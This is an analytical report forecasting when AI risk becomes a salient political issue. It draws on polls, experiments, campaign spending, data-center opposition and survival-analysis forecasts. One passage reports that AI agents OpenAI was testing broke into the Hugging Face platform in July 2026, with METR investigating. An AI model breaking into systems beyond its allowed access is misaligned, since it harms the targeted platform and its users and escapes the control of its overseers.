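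In a Pew survey from June 2025, 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high. Asked to explain why in their own words, they most often said that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. No government department is responsible for that and no party has a bill about it, so it is hard to see how this worry would turn into a demand on politicians.

### How far catastrophic risk figures

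Catastrophic risk means the risk of civilization-scale harm, including humans permanently losing control of AI systems. Most Americans agree that it is a danger when a pollster suggests it. In May 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI widely known, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% thought AI threatened humanity's future, while 22% disagreed.

Far fewer people choose AI over other dangers. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked Americans which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction. About 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI, which also came behind climate change, an asteroid and a pandemic. So many more people agree that AI is a risk than rank it first, even when the alternatives are other catastrophes rather than everyday concerns like grocery prices. Both polls are more than three years old, and the order may have changed.

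More recent polls measure something broader. The 43% in the Puck survey who expected AI to be harmful for humanity could have been thinking of extinction, unemployment or bad art. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 91% of Americans considered guardrails on AI important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes. Those standards would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, among other things. The second question mentioned a drawback, slower development, but most respondents would expect it to fall on AI companies.

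Gallup's data can't show how much of AI's score comes from fear of catastrophe. Across the seven polls from March to September 2026, roughly 20 to 65 of about 7,000 respondents named technology. Even if a fifth of them meant loss of control, that would be 4 to 13 people in seven months, too few to track over time.

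## Events, news coverage and political leaders in the case of AI

During 2026, AI received the kinds of publicity that had drawn public attention to earlier issues, including alarming incidents, expert warnings and politicians eager to talk about it. None of this raised AI's salience enough for Gallup's poll to detect.

### Two incidents and a flat series

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on such risks, reported in its newsletter that public attention to them surged.

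The table shows what Americans were telling Gallup in those months. The readings before March come from an earlier release, Gallup (2026).

| Month | Computers/technology | All economic problems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Under 0.5% | 30% |
| December 2025 | 1% | 35% |
| January 2026 | Under 0.5% | 28% |
| February 2026 | Under 0.5% | 25% |
| March 2026 | Under 0.5% | 32% |
| April 2026 | 1% | 32% |
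| May 2026 | Under 0.5% | 37% |
| June 2026 | Under 0.5% | 36% |
| July 2026 (Hugging Face break-in) | Under 0.5% | 28% |
| August 2026 | 1% | 38% |
| September 2026 (Coxon's resignation) | 1% | 31% |

With Gallup's sample size, one extra respondent could account for the change in AI's score after the break-in, so the change is weak evidence that the score at least doubled.

If the true share was 0.4% throughout, a poll using simple random sampling would show 1% about 37% of the time, or in about four months out of eleven, which is how often it did. The series would include two such readings in a row about two-thirds of the time. But 0.4% fits well partly because it is close to the average of the readings, so the fit doesn't prove that nothing changed. A real doubling to 0.8% in August would look the same.

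The poll does make a larger rise unlikely. If the true share had reached 2% in both August and September, Gallup would have reported 1% or less in both months only about one time in a hundred. Gallup weights its samples, so the real error is somewhat larger than these figures imply.

The interview dates also make the results harder to interpret. Gallup interviewed people from July 1 to 19, so some may have answered before they could have heard about the break-in. The September interviews began on September 1 and may have missed much of the reaction to Coxon. The August poll is the clearest measure after the break-in, but mentions of economic problems rose by ten points that month, leaving less room for other answers.

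### What the incidents lacked

The break-in met only some of Birkland's criteria for a potential focusing event. It was rare, but few people could see any harm to themselves, and many had probably never heard of Hugging Face. Ebola, by contrast, involved a patient, a hospital and people in quarantine when it reached 5% on the same Gallup question in 2014. Coxon's resignation was closer to an elite cue from an expert than to a focusing event.

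The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, gives several reasons why AI might not produce a shock that changes politics:

- Near-misses attract little attention. If safeguards mostly work, the chance of a disaster could grow without a series of small, visible harms to warn people.
- The cause may emerge late. A cyberattack that used AI looks at first like any other, and by the time investigators establish AI's role, the public may have moved on.
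- Job losses may be gradual, with slightly fewer openings each year and no single month that makes headlines.

The break-in is a small test of these ideas. People knew within weeks that AI agents were responsible, so late attribution can't explain the weak response. Lack of visible harm is a better explanation, though a single case can't show what a more damaging event would do.

Leicht also thinks the first shock will matter most, because politicians will take positions then and stick to them. Public opinion on nuclear power, by contrast, moved much further after Chernobyl than after the earlier accident at Three Mile Island. But his claim is mainly about politicians, who may be harder to move a second time.

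### News coverage and its framing

A forecaster would like monthly counts of AI news in many countries, like the ones Schmidt and colleagues made for climate change. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff 2024) uses narrower data, consisting of 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 tweets by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles. Schiff used software to identify whether each text presented AI as a source of innovation and growth, an ethical and social problem, or a contest with rivals such as China. A text could fall into more than one group.

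| Source | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Tweets by members of Congress | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| New York Times articles | 90% | 68% | 69% |

Articles are much longer than tweets, which probably explains much of the gap. Still, Times readers were already seeing plenty about AI's social risks in 2019, when hardly any members of the public were tweeting about them.

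Schiff then tested whose attention moved first. Rises in public attention tended to come before rises in attention from Congress, and this was the strongest link he found between the public, the press and politicians. But it held only when the public discussed AI in general or its economic side, not when it discussed ethics. He warns that his methods offer only limited evidence of causation. People who tweeted about AI in 2018 were an unusual group, and the study ends three years before ChatGPT.

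Google searches are more recent evidence of which stories interest the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after hundreds of experts signed a statement on the subject in 2023 and governments held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicides of young people who had been using chatbots. Unlike the Hugging Face break-in, those stories had identifiable victims whom parents could imagine as their own children.

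### A politician's speech, tested on 11,418 people

Does attention from politicians mobilize people? Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran an experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, after publicly registering their plan. They randomly assigned 11,418 adults to read one of three short speeches by a fictional politician, or none:

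- The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic speech predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced speech combined the two.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on the website Change.org.

The people who read no speech were already fairly receptive. In that group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The speeches changed the last two figures as follows:

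| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but this holds for only two of the three speeches. The pessimistic speech, which most resembles a warning about AI, increased people's demand for government action the most but did not change their willingness to sign.

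The speeches also brought people's views closer together. The pessimistic speech raised worries about jobs mostly among people who started out optimistic, and the optimistic speech lowered them among pessimists. The Clinton administration's Kyoto campaign, by contrast, drove partisans apart. Battiston and colleagues think this convergence helps explain why parties have not taken up AI. Parties look for issues that divide voters, and they don't yet know who will gain or lose from AI.

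The main weakness is that the fictional politician had no party, so the experiment tested arguments more than the partisan cues that Zaller describes. A real campaign also repeats its message for months. When the researchers contacted 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Willingness to sign a petition is also only a rough measure of salience. About 3% of the sample signed one, and the researchers couldn't match those signatures to the speeches.

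### Parties without a clear side

In a July 2026 Pew Research Center survey covering 12 issues, 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI, while 23% sided with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. The next highest share agreeing with neither party was 33%, on the budget deficit. When Pew asked registered voters which issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, AI didn't reach the 4% needed to appear in the published list.

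Among senior congressional staff, 14% named energy as one of voters' top three issues and 6% named AI. The share naming energy was 19% among Republican staff and 8% among Democratic staff (Punchbowl News). Anger about data centers and power bills could reach Congress as an energy issue.

American voters may not have taken a side on AI because they hear conflicting positions from the leaders of their own party. The Trump administration wants to block state AI laws, while Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis criticize the technology companies. Among Democrats, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium on building data centers, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has to consider his donors in the industry.

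This could change at a fairly predictable time. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) expects presidential primaries to intensify the conflict from late 2027, because candidates need issues that set them apart from rivals in their own party.

Battiston and colleagues report that AI and automation aren't prominent in European parties' platforms or social media either. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, so even a major law produced little conflict between parties.

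In Asia, some of the clearest cues from political leaders have favored AI. Both main candidates in South Korea's 2025 presidential election promised investments of about 100 trillion won (roughly $70 billion). Japan's parliament passed a law that year to promote AI that includes no fines for companies. This kind of competition could make AI salient as a national ambition without making its risks salient, and a count of people who mention "AI" wouldn't distinguish between the two.

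### Campaign money and the midterms

AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the 2026 midterms through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI groups had spent more than $50 million, including $22 million from groups that favor light regulation and nearly $28 million from groups that want stricter safety rules. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, put spending on congressional races alone at $43.3 million by mid-July, citing the nonprofit OpenSecrets. Leading the Future, the largest industry group, had raised over $100 million by June.

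Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) argues that the AI industry's campaign spending made AI a more visible issue for voters. Most of the industry groups' ads never mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), because polls showed that most voters were skeptical of it. Ads about other subjects give voters no cue about AI, so if the spending did make the issue more visible, news stories about the money probably did more than the advertising. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported that by late October a backlash in both parties had led the groups to change tactics.

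Democrats won control of Congress in November. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped them, and Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans with AI super PAC support lost. But Republicans did badly overall that year, so showing that AI money or anger over AI lost them seats would require comparing these candidates with similar Republicans who had no such support.

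One post-election poll suggests the effect was small. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In a House race with 250,000 voters, 1% is 2,500 people, enough to decide only a very close contest even if they all voted the same way.

Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. They were willing to see AI companies punished, but chose their representatives for other reasons.

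### Whether AI becomes an issue under its own name

Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that politicians use AI to make points they were already making. AI's effects are diffuse and hard for voters to trace, so politicians who notice the subject ask how it fits their existing work. Sanders treats it as another case of corporate power, and Hawley as another reason to attack big technology companies.

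On this view, AI's salience depends on how strongly people feel a grievance and whether AI is the most useful way to talk about it, compared with whatever else is in the news. Both have little to do with AI, so inflation could affect AI politics more than a new model does. Leicht expects AI to show up inside larger issues such as jobs, inequality and the environment, writing that "once it's salient, we don't call it AI anymore". He therefore thinks low readings for AI in issue polls are misleading.

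The midterms fit this account in some respects. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done but felt the world was slipping out of their control (Mills). Leicht had also predicted that the results would be hard to interpret because AI wouldn't decide the election.

However, Gallup's figures don't yet show concern about AI being recorded under other categories. Mentions of unemployment were low, and between March and September 2026 mentions of corporate corruption never exceeded 1%, while mentions of the gap between rich and poor stayed between 1% and 3%. Unless we specify in advance which categories should rise, the theory can explain any poll result.

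The strongest opposing view is that AI's effects will become so large and personal that voters will name AI itself as an issue. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models doubling about every four months, and calculates that at that rate the best models will be 250 times as capable by the election. He expects job losses, misuse and government surveillance to affect people directly. Among US voters, 46% already feel negative about AI and 26% feel positive.

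McGuire's argument depends on a link between capability and attention that polls haven't shown so far. At a doubling every four months, capabilities would have more than quadrupled between December 2025 and September 2026, yet Gallup's technology category stayed at 1% or below. This evidence isn't decisive, because the S-curve also starts out nearly flat. But "250 times as capable" is a poor guide to how many people will lose their jobs, and when.

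Part of Leicht's own argument supports McGuire. He expects people to blame AI for unemployment whatever its real cause. If they do, some will presumably name AI as the problem in polls, and the technology category could rise further than AI's effects justify. A single politician could also lead people to blame AI for an old grievance. GZERO Media quotes an observer who suggests watching for someone who does with AI what Donald Trump did with trade in 2016, when he won over workers angry about automation and globalization.

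### Data centers as a local route

Opposition to data centers is the most active form of AI politics in the United States, and it has grown much as opposition to reactor sites once did. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, more than 800 community groups in 49 states oppose data center projects, and that number more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. Opponents stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. They blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times the previous year's quarterly average. The post gives these figures secondhand. Delayed projects may also still go ahead. The post also cites a Gallup poll from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centers near their communities.

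On November 3, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centers (Mills). These places weren't typical, since a question usually reaches the ballot only where opponents have already organized. The results are still compatible with AI's 1% in Cygnal's poll, because such votes measure opinion more than salience. A ballot measure covers one issue, so a voter can reject a data center without giving up a preferred position on prices or immigration.

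Ipsos' *Over half of Britons oppose new data centres in their local area* (2026) found in late November that 53% would oppose a data center near them and 16% would support one. People worried about energy bills, the environment and the effect on communities. But British opponents have fewer ways to block projects than American ones, because local votes are rare in Britain and the national government can overrule councils, as it did in 2025 when it approved data centers in Buckinghamshire and Hertfordshire that local councils had refused. As in the reactor disputes, similar levels of opposition could leave a stronger movement in the country where local activists can stop projects.

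It is less clear that such a movement would draw attention to AI's other risks. The LessWrong post concedes that none of these groups is protesting against AI in the abstract. They could supply organizers and sympathetic politicians for a wider campaign, but they could also lose interest if companies agreed to pay for their own electricity, as some Democrats have proposed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, promised higher charges on data centers in her 2026 campaign (GZERO Media).

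### Which messages mobilize people

Trippenbach and colleagues tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed every participant 15 sets of four. For each set, participants picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the researchers could rank all 18 without asking anyone to sort the whole list.

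Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children came second and performed most consistently, and messages about weapons of mass destruction came third. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

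This method measures only relative appeal, so all six themes might move people to act, or none might. The researchers also work for organizations that campaign on AI, and they asked people what they would do rather than observing their behavior.

The pessimistic speech in Battiston and colleagues' experiment was about jobs, the winning theme. It made people more likely to want government action but no more willing to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups may explain why. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. If this is common, layoffs could make many people anxious about AI well before they start asking politicians to act.

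## Turning past cases into a forecast for each country

Reference class forecasting predicts how a case will turn out from the outcomes of similar past cases, instead of from its own details. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed the method in *Intuitive Prediction* because people, including experts, tend to ignore past outcomes even when they know them. For AI, the details include its capabilities, the companies' lobbying and the coming primaries, while the past outcomes include the number of years climate change took to reach 10% in the polls.

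*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they would finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had taken, the team's expert said about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team took eight years. An average of only the teams that finished would hide the chance of never finishing. Likewise, a forecast of when AI risk becomes salient has to include past issues that never did.

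Flyvbjerg gives three steps: choose a class of past cases, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new case in it. The class has to be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable to the new case. Kahneman and Tversky add a final correction that moves the forecaster's own estimate toward the class average. Planners mostly use the method to forecast the cost and duration of construction projects, and even there Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, see open questions about when it works. Applying it to public attention is harder to justify.

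### Ten country-issue pairs

Cases that look too different to compare may become comparable in another unit. Kahneman and Tversky suggest, for example, comparing projects by the percentage they ran over budget instead of by cost. Political issues can be compared by the number of years between an early expert warning and the first time 10% of people name the issue in response to the country's main open survey question.

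The table applies this to ten country-issue pairs, each covering one issue in one country. A pair is censored if it had not reached 10% when observation ended.

| Pair | Clock starts | Reached 10% | Lag (years) | Evidence for the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, nuclear power | About 1972 | 1976 | 4 | Inferred from that year's election campaign |
| Germany, nuclear power | 1977 | 1986 | 9 | Politbarometer, 46% |
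| Britain, climate and environment | 1979 | 1989 | 10 | Ipsos, about a third |
| Germany, climate and environment | 1979 | 1990 | 11 | Politbarometer, 25% |
| United States, ozone | 1974 | Not by 1987 | 13, censored | Assumed |
| United States, pandemics | 2005 | 2020 | 15 | Gallup, 13% in March |
| Britain, pandemics | 2005 | 2020 | 15 | Ipsos, 85% in April |
| Germany, pandemics | 2005 | 2020 | 15 | Politbarometer, top problem |
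| United States, climate and environment | 1979 | Not by 2026 | 47, censored | Gallup, 1% in September 2026 |
| United States, nuclear power | 1957 | Not by 2026 | 69, censored | Assumed |

Almost every row involves a judgment that another forecaster could make differently. The German figures come from *Umwelteinstellungen in Deutschland von 1971 bis 2019* (Schipperges 2020), a report for Germany's environment agency that averages the Politbarometer's results by year. The available series starts in 1986, the year of Chernobyl, so Germans may have crossed the threshold earlier. In a 1971 survey that Schipperges cites, 76% of West Germans shown 11 cards naming reforms picked fighting pollution and noise as especially important, more than picked any other.

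The Politbarometer also counts nuclear power as an environmental problem, and answers about it dominated from 1986 to 1989, so the table dates the German climate pair to 1990. But Schipperges thinks many people that year had East Germany's pollution in mind, so even this date may have little to do with climate change.

The British date is firmer. The environment was not among the ten issues Britons named most in September 1984, the lowest of which scored 5%, according to Ipsos MORI's *40th anniversary edition* (2014). But the 1989 peak covers several issues, so ozone has no British row of its own. In a July 1990 poll, Britons worried especially about global warming, the ozone layer, nuclear power stations and traffic fumes, according to AMSR, a market research archive.

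Observation of ozone in the United States ends in 1987 because the Montreal Protocol removed much of the reason to worry. This is a problem for the method used below. In *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, Kaplan and Meier usually assume that the reason observation stops is unrelated to how soon the event would have happened, and they warn that this "deserves careful scrutiny". The ozone case violates this assumption, since early government action may have kept ozone from reaching 10%.

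The table leaves out one clear British crossing, on nuclear weapons. In 1983, 30.1% of Britons named them as an important issue, and in 1991 only 1.5% did, according to RUSI's *Forty years on from the Greenham Common protests*. But Britons had already marched against these weapons in the late 1950s, before the Ipsos series began, so the 1983 figure measures a revival. Downs expected revivals to come more easily than first rises.

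The American climate row depends on which survey question is used. When Gallup asked what the country's top problem would be in the future, 14% named the environment one year and 11% the next, more than named any other problem. Those two results together would count as a crossing.

### A Kaplan–Meier estimate by hand

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates S(t), the share of cases in which the event has not happened t years after the clock started. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients survive. As *Survival Analysis Part I* explains, each patient contributes information for as long as researchers know that the event has not happened to them, so a censored case still counts for the years when someone was watching it. The formula is:

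S(tⱼ) = S(tⱼ₋₁) × (1 − dⱼ / nⱼ)

Here tⱼ is a time at which at least one crossing happened, dⱼ is the number of crossings at that time, and nⱼ is the number of pairs that were still under observation and had not yet crossed just before tⱼ. S starts at 1.

| Years since clock started | Pairs at risk (n) | Crossings (d) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 × 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80 |
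| 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.80 × 7/8 = 0.70 |
| 11 | 7 | 1 | 0.70 × 6/7 = 0.60 |
| 13 | 6 | 0 (ozone leaves) | 0.60 |
| 15 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 × 2/5 = 0.24 |

After year 15 only two American pairs remain, and S stays at 0.24. Leaving ozone out of the calculation would lower the final value to 0.22, and treating it as an issue that people were still watching in 2026 would raise the value to 0.30.

With ten cases, the standard error of the 0.24 is about 0.15, so the true value could be anywhere from close to zero to about 0.5. That range is too narrow because the calculation assumes the pairs are independent, but the three pandemic crossings came from one virus. Counting them as a single case raises the final value to 0.33.

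All three censored pairs are American. Across its four pairs, the United States had one crossing in 144 years of observation, while Germany had three in 35. Americans may take longer to adopt a new issue, but 10% is also easier to reach on the Ipsos index than on Gallup's question. It is probably easier to reach on the Politbarometer too, because it asks for a second problem after the first. On the European Union's prompted list, the environment and climate change scored 10% in spring 2025 even though they ranked ninth, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Polls reveal citizen support for climate action and energy transition*. A stricter comparison would set a different threshold for each survey, such as the score of its fifth-ranked issue.

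### The chance of a crossing by the end of 2028

Suppose an issue is t years past its starting date and hasn't reached 10%. Its chance of doing so within two more years is:

P = 1 − S(t + 2) / S(t)

Dividing by S(t) limits the comparison to past issues that had also gone t years without crossing. For AI, t is the time from the chosen starting date to the end of 2026. Gallup's latest reading is from September, so the calculation assumes that AI stays below 10% for the rest of the year.

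Four starting dates are plausible: July 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about losing control of advanced AI; November 2022, when ChatGPT came out; May 2023, when experts issued their statement on extinction; and July 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

| Clock starts | Years elapsed by end of 2026 | Chance by end of 2028, Kaplan–Meier | Chance by end of 2028, smoothed |
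|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 12.5 | 0% | 23% |
| November 2022 | 4.1 | 0% | 3% |
| May 2023 | 3.6 | 10% | 3% |
| July 2026 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% |

The Kaplan–Meier results are hard to trust because they depend so much on the start date and a few past cases. Starting in May 2023 gives 10% only because Sweden crossed after four years, and AI will reach four years from that date during 2027. Starting six months earlier gives zero, because AI has already passed the four-year mark. Starting in 2014 gives 0% by the end of 2028 but 60% by the end of 2029, when AI reaches the age at which COVID-19 produced three crossings. Counting those three crossings as one lowers the 60% to 33%.

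Smoothing with a hazard rate, the chance that an issue crosses in the next year if it hasn't already, removes these jumps. In the first eight years after a warning, the ten pairs had one crossing in a combined 76 years of observation, or about 1.3% a year. From year 8 to year 15 they had six in 46, or 13% a year, and after that they had none in 86. The last column shows the two-year chance, 1 − e^(−2h), where h is the yearly rate. The eight-year boundary is a judgment made after seeing the data, and it is part of why the two groups differ so sharply.

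The smoothed estimate varies about ninefold depending on when the clock starts. Starting in 2014 is the most consistent choice, because most of the historical clocks also start with experts warning long before the public noticed. ChatGPT was a product rather than a warning, and the 2023 statement resembles James Hansen's 1988 testimony on warming, which the table doesn't use as a starting date. Still, the 23% comes mostly from one pandemic that happened to arrive 15 years after a bird flu scare. If the hazard is instead constant, seven crossings in 208 years of observation imply a rate of about 3.4% a year, or a 6% to 7% chance over two years.

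### An event-driven model

Several of these crossings followed a disaster, and a disaster doesn't become due after a certain number of years. An event-driven model therefore ignores the time since the first warning and asks how often large incidents happen and how often they move the public:

P = 1 − exp(−r × q × T)

- r is the number of large incidents per year.
- q is the chance that one of them takes the issue past 10% in a given country.
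- T is the number of years in the forecast.

On average, r × q × T incidents will push the issue over the threshold during the period. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one does so is P = 1 − exp(−r × q × T).

Nuclear accidents give a rough estimate of q. The count below covers seven combinations of an accident and a country.

- **Germany** was above 10% after both Chernobyl and Fukushima. The environment averaged 20% in 2011, twice its 2010 level (Schipperges).
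- **Sweden** was above it after Three Mile Island, judging by how the issue dominated politics.
- **The United States** stayed below it after all three accidents (assumed).
- **Britain** stayed below it after Fukushima (assumed).

That is three out of seven, so q is about 0.43. Britain's responses to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are missing because no usable reading separates them from other concerns.

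The estimate of 0.43 is probably too high. Sweden had crossed the threshold before Three Mile Island, and German mentions of the environment already averaged 10% in 2010, when the government was extending the lives of its reactors. Without those two cases, the estimate is one in five, or 0.2.

The sample also contains only famous accidents. The Ipsos chart of British concern about defense has the same problem. It labels nine events, from the American bombing of Libya in 1986 to the Russian invasion of Ukraine, and concern reached at least 20% at every one, but it doesn't label the wars and attacks that caused little concern in Britain.

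Some issues also become salient without a disaster. In Britain, mentions of the environment grew from 2% in September 2012 to 21% in October 2019 (Circular Online's *Environmental anxiety hits highest level since 1990*). In Germany, they grew from an average of 6% in 2018 to 59% in late September 2019, which Clean Energy Wire attributes to hot, dry summers, the school strikes and arguments over policies such as the coal phase-out. The event-driven model has no term for this, but a forecaster could add a background rate b, so that P = 1 − exp(−(r × q + b) × T). A b of 1% a year would raise P by at most two percentage points over two years.

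### Partial pooling

Partial pooling puts each country's estimate of q between its own record and the average of all countries. The more data a country has, the closer its estimate stays to its own record. Using only each country's own record would give Germany a q of 100% based on two accidents and the United States a q of zero based on three, while using the average for every country would ignore real differences between them.

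Kahneman and Tversky use the same reasoning in an example about book sales. An expert expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, and similar books sell 4,000 on average. The expert thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which Kahneman and Tversky convert into a predictability of 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

The calculation can include the average by adding imaginary accidents to each country's record and assuming they had the average result. The table adds four, which is an illustrative number. Germany's estimate is then (2 + 4 × 0.43) / (2 + 4), or 0.62.

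| Country | Accidents counted | Crossings | Own record | Partially pooled q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Sweden | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Britain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| United States | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

Seven observations are too few to estimate how strongly to pull each country toward the average. With more data, a statistician would normally do this with a multilevel model, like the one Latré and colleagues applied to the Fukushima polls. If the average counted as one extra accident instead of four, the estimates would be 0.81 for Germany and 0.11 for the United States.

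### Germany and the United States compared

The pooled estimates describe how these countries responded to nuclear accidents. To apply them to AI, a forecaster has to adjust for how the two issues differ in each country. The multipliers below are illustrative. Values above 1 raise q, and values below 1 lower it.

| Factor | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Party system | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| News system | 1.0 | 1.0 |
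| Economic conditions | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Exposure to AI | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Combined | 1.62 | 0.63 |

**Party system.** Germany's reaction to reactor accidents drew on the Green party and an old protest movement, and Germany has no equivalent party or movement for AI. Leicht expects the US presidential primaries to intensify conflict over AI, and they fall within the forecast period.

The news system multiplier stays at 1 because we lack comparable counts of AI news. German coverage of Fukushima is a poor substitute because Germany's long dispute over nuclear power shaped it.

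**Economic conditions.** Kenny (2022) found that the priority Britons gave to environmental protection over four decades largely followed the economy and major environmental events. In the United States, Gallup found that 13% of people named an economic problem in March and April 2020, when COVID-19 crossed the threshold, compared with 86% in February 2009 and 31% in September 2026. AI would therefore face more competition from economic concerns than COVID-19 did, though much less than in a financial crisis. In Germany, AI would also compete with climate and energy, which returned to the top of the Politbarometer in August 2026 for the first time in three years (Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot topic, widespread support* (2026)).

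**Exposure.** Many of the leading AI companies are American, as are most of the data centers that have provoked organized opposition. An AI incident is therefore more likely to have American victims or an American culprit.

The next table gives the chance of reaching 10% by the end of 2028 for three assumed values of r, with T equal to two years. The German columns also assume that AI is still below 10% there at the end of 2026, since no regular German figure is available.

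| Large incidents per year (assumed) | United States, pooled q | Germany, pooled q | United States, adjusted | Germany, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 22% | 15% | 14% |
| 1 | 39% | 71% | 55% | 54% |

Based on the nuclear record alone, and at the lower rates, Germany is about twice as likely as the United States to cross. After the adjustments, the two are level. Changing the American exposure multiplier from 1.5 to 1 would put Germany ahead again, at 14% against 10% in the middle row. There is too little evidence to say which country will cross first.

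The incident rate, r, affects the forecast far more than any trait of the country. Between 1979 and 2011 the world had three reactor accidents of this kind, or about 0.1 a year. AI has no comparable record, and its rate depends on which incidents count as large. If the Hugging Face break-in counts, an r of one a year looks more reasonable, but the United States then has a fourth incident that failed to reach 10%, which lowers its pooled q to about 0.19. The two-year chance, before any adjustment, is then 31%. A forecaster who raised r because of the break-in but kept the old q would get 39%.

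Forecasters with strong views can use Kahneman and Tversky's last step, which moves an estimate toward the average. Suppose a forecaster believes that fast progress in AI gives the United States a 40% chance of crossing by the end of 2028. The constant-hazard average for the ten pairs is about 7%. If we assume the forecaster's judgments have a predictability of 0.3, the corrected estimate is 7 + 0.3 × (40 − 7), or about 17%. This is a loose use of the method, which Kahneman and Tversky designed for quantities such as sales.

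When predictability is low, knowing about a country's parties, newspapers and economy narrows the range of possible outcomes only a little. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class, where ρ is the predictability. With ρ at 0.3, a forecaster who has studied the country should still give a range about 95% as wide as that of someone who knows only the ten past cases.

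## How forecasts of AI's salience have performed

Few people have made numerical forecasts of how salient AI will become. Nearly all the forecasts with known results concern the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's top problem at the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected that share to rise much more than it did, and a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

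### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, ran the largest of these exercises. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. The survey covered benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, the risk ratings OpenAI gives its own models, and Gallup's poll. The correct answer to the Gallup question was the average of the last four monthly polls of 2025.

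The median forecast was 2%, more than four times the level when the forecasts were made. The result was 0.625%, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that analyzed the survey with its organizers.

The forecasters were not typical Americans. Most had heard about the survey from AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly, for example in human extinction. People who worry this much about AI may well overestimate how soon other people will start to worry about it.

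A few respondents forecast more than 5%. Some of them thought AI's effect on jobs and growing concern about its safety would make public attention spike. But Epoch AI suspects that many respondents gave the question little thought and picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

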